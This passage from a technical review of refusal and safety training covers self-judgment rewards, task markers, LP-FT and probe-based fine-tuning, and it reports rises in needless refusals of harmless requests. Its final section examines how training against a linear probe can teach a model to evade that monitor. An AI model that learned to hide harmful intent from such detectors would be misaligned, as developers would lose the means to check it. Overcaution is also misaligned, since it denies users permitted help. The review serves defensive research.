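4. Turn the verdicts into rewards and update the model.

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
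| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

A safe but inappropriate response, such as a needless refusal, has its reward multiplied by −1. The update then compares each response with the others for the same request:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model judges a request harmful, and two of its eight responses are refusals while six give harmful help. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each refusal therefore gets an advantage of 1.73 and each harmful answer gets −0.58, so training makes the refusals more likely.

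If the model had judged the same request safe, all the rewards and their standard deviation would be half as large, so the advantages would be identical. The verdict on the request therefore cancels out as long as the model gives the same one all eight times. SDGO rewards agreement between the judgment of the request and the response, but only the model's judgment of the response then affects the advantages. In effect, the model learns to avoid answers that it would call harmful or inappropriate.

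After three training rounds of 2,000 examples each, no attack on the main test succeeded against either model. Before training, 34% had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and 81% against Qwen2.5-7B. GPT scored these outcomes, so the models could not have improved their results just by judging themselves more leniently. The share of cases in which Qwen called a request harmful and still gave harmful help fell from 62% to zero. On new requests, including two kinds of jailbreak absent from training, 3% of attacks on Qwen succeeded, down from 51%. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose by 4 percentage points in both models.

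Another experiment tests whether refusal now follows recognition. The researchers trained Qwen on 2,520 examples of judging harmful requests, without showing it how to respond to them. If judgment controls behavior, better judgment should produce more refusals. This extra training reduced successful attacks from 3% to zero in the model that had undergone SDGO. The rate stayed at 6% in the model given ordinary safety training and fell only from 51% to 46% in the untreated model. These results are consistent with SDGO linking refusal to judgment, but a starting rate of 3% left little room to show an effect. All the requests in the extra training were harmful, so it could also have taught the model to call any request harmful.

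### Choosing between checking and answering

In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) have the model generate the decision to check a request as part of its output. They worked with faulty science questions instead of harmful ones, such as how many gears a robot arm can carry if each small gear weighs −2 kg. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the fault in 95% of such questions when asked to look for one, but in only 10.8% when asked to answer them.

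For each training question, they collected two outputs from the same model, an ordinary answer and a diagnosis of the fault. They put one marker in front of the answer and a different one in front of the diagnosis, then fine-tuned the model on both. It now produces a marker first, which commits it to a task before it starts on the content. The loss for one output with N further tokens is

L_mode = L_marker + (1/N) Σ Lᵢ

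so the marker counts as much as the rest of the text. Under ordinary averaging, the marker on a 200-token answer would have a weight of 1/201. The two outputs for a question are then combined:

L_question = L_checking + 0.6·L_answering

After training on its own outputs, the model recognized the fault in 67.8% of test questions without any hint, compared with 42.7% after training on GPT-4's outputs. Training on its own outputs lowered its accuracy on two ordinary reasoning tests by about 1 point or less.

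The model learned less from the data about when to check than the design suggests. The training set contained only questions that at least one annotator had judged faulty, and each question appeared with both markers. The marker loss alone is lowest when the model gives the checking marker a probability of 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, for every question. In the model's outputs, the checking marker appeared on 54% of faulty questions, 32% of causal reasoning questions and 20% of difficult science questions. Its use varied with the type of question, but the training set had no valid questions from which the model could learn to skip the check.

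The marker also did not fully control what followed. On faulty questions, a quarter of the outputs began with the answering marker but still diagnosed the fault. A version for harmful requests would need harmless requests in its training data and a test of whether changing the marker changes the answer.

### What an LP-FT version of refusal training would require

LP-FT fits a head on frozen features and then trains the whole network from that starting point. For refusal, a developer would first freeze the chat model and fit a readout that separates requests to refuse from requests to answer. The readout would have to affect the text, for instance by raising the scores of the words that open a refusal. The developer would then train the readout and the model together. For a fair comparison, the developer would also run the same joint training without the first stage and test both models on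 unfamiliar harmful and harmless requests.

LP-FT and the probe-loss method use a probe differently. In the probe-loss method, training changes the model's features by pushing the states of every answer toward the harmless side of the probe, which the developer then discards. In LP-FT, the fitted probe stays in the finished model as its readout and must still separate harmful from harmless requests. A good readout leaves only small errors, so fine-tuning hardly needs to change the features.

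Separate methods have used each half of the procedure. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) freeze the model and train only an addition to its output head, using written refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut compliance on one set of harmful requests from 58.1% to 2.3%. But the score for handling harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 73.5 to 36.5, probably because the head had learned from refusals alone. When a separate probe switched the new head on only for predicted harmful answers, compliance was 6.6% and the score on harmless requests was 62.5. The head's training data included requests from the same collection as the harmful test requests. With a head trained on another collection, compliance was 29.6%. Han and colleagues did not then train the rest of the model.

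The method PreSafe has the joint training but not the first stage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, start from the observation that reasoning models refuse far more reliably with their reasoning switched off. They record which requests a safe model refuses, train a small text classifier on those decisions, and use it to assign a refusal probability to each training request. A linear head on the reasoning model learns to predict this probability from the states before reasoning begins. The head and the model train together, alongside ordinary training on refusals and reasoned answers:

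L = L_task + λ·L_head

The head is then discarded. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the extra signal lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 18.8%, compared with 53.6% when λ was zero. The model also refused 11.4% of everyday Alpaca requests, up from 4.0%.

Fitting PreSafe's head before the joint training, as in LP-FT, would be a small change, but nobody appears to have published a test of LP-FT for refusal. In Tomihari and Sato's sentiment experiments, LP-FT left the classes of unfamiliar reviews better separated in the features than ordinary fine-tuning did, which is a modest reason to try it. The theory predicts that LP-FT will help most where the existing readout is poor, as in a model without refusals, and little in a chat model that already refuses well.

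### Whether the detector still works afterward

Training on a detector may teach a model to evade it, which would leave developers without a way to check the result. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that research on such training is reasonable.

The frozen probe supports the worry, since it stopped flagging harmful answers that the model still gave. But a new linear probe fitted after training still works, which is evidence against it. On held-out answers, the new probe's AUROC was 0.87 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama after training with a retrained probe, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. Its AUROC also stayed high on harmful requests from an independent source. In the reinitialized regime, some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer did not.

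To keep monitoring such a model, a developer therefore has to refit the probe using trustworthy labels. These labels are easy to get for openly harmful text, but may be unavailable when a model hides its intentions.

The evidence is also limited because the held-out answers came from a fixed collection. The new probe showed that the model still represents harm in text it is given, but a monitor has to catch harmful answers that the trained model writes itself. Those answers are the most likely to escape detection, because training has selected for answers that the probes score as harmless.

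Some of the surviving signal may also come from vocabulary. In a harmless dessert recipe from one of the trained models, the fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". This is a false alarm, though the researchers take it as a sign that harm remains detectable. A text-only classifier would show how much of the AUROC depends on such words. Lee and colleagues tested one on the harmfully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with separate prompts for fitting and testing. It reached 0.813, while the frozen probe reached 0.824 to 0.942.

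How the probe is used in training also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of training a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with a probe. The first added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so training could directly change the internal states that the probe reads. The AUROC of the probes used in training ended at 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, which suggests slight evasion of the probes.

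In the second, the probe only ranked finished responses, and the model learned to prefer the lowest-scoring one. This reduced toxic responses from 23% to 14%, and a newly trained probe still scored 0.926. When a text classifier ranked the responses instead, toxicity fell to 11%, but a newly trained probe scored only 0.770. The experiment used one random seed and a very small model. If the result holds up, keeping probes out of training would not be enough to protect them, because training on a text classifier's rankings can also make a model's internal states harder to read.
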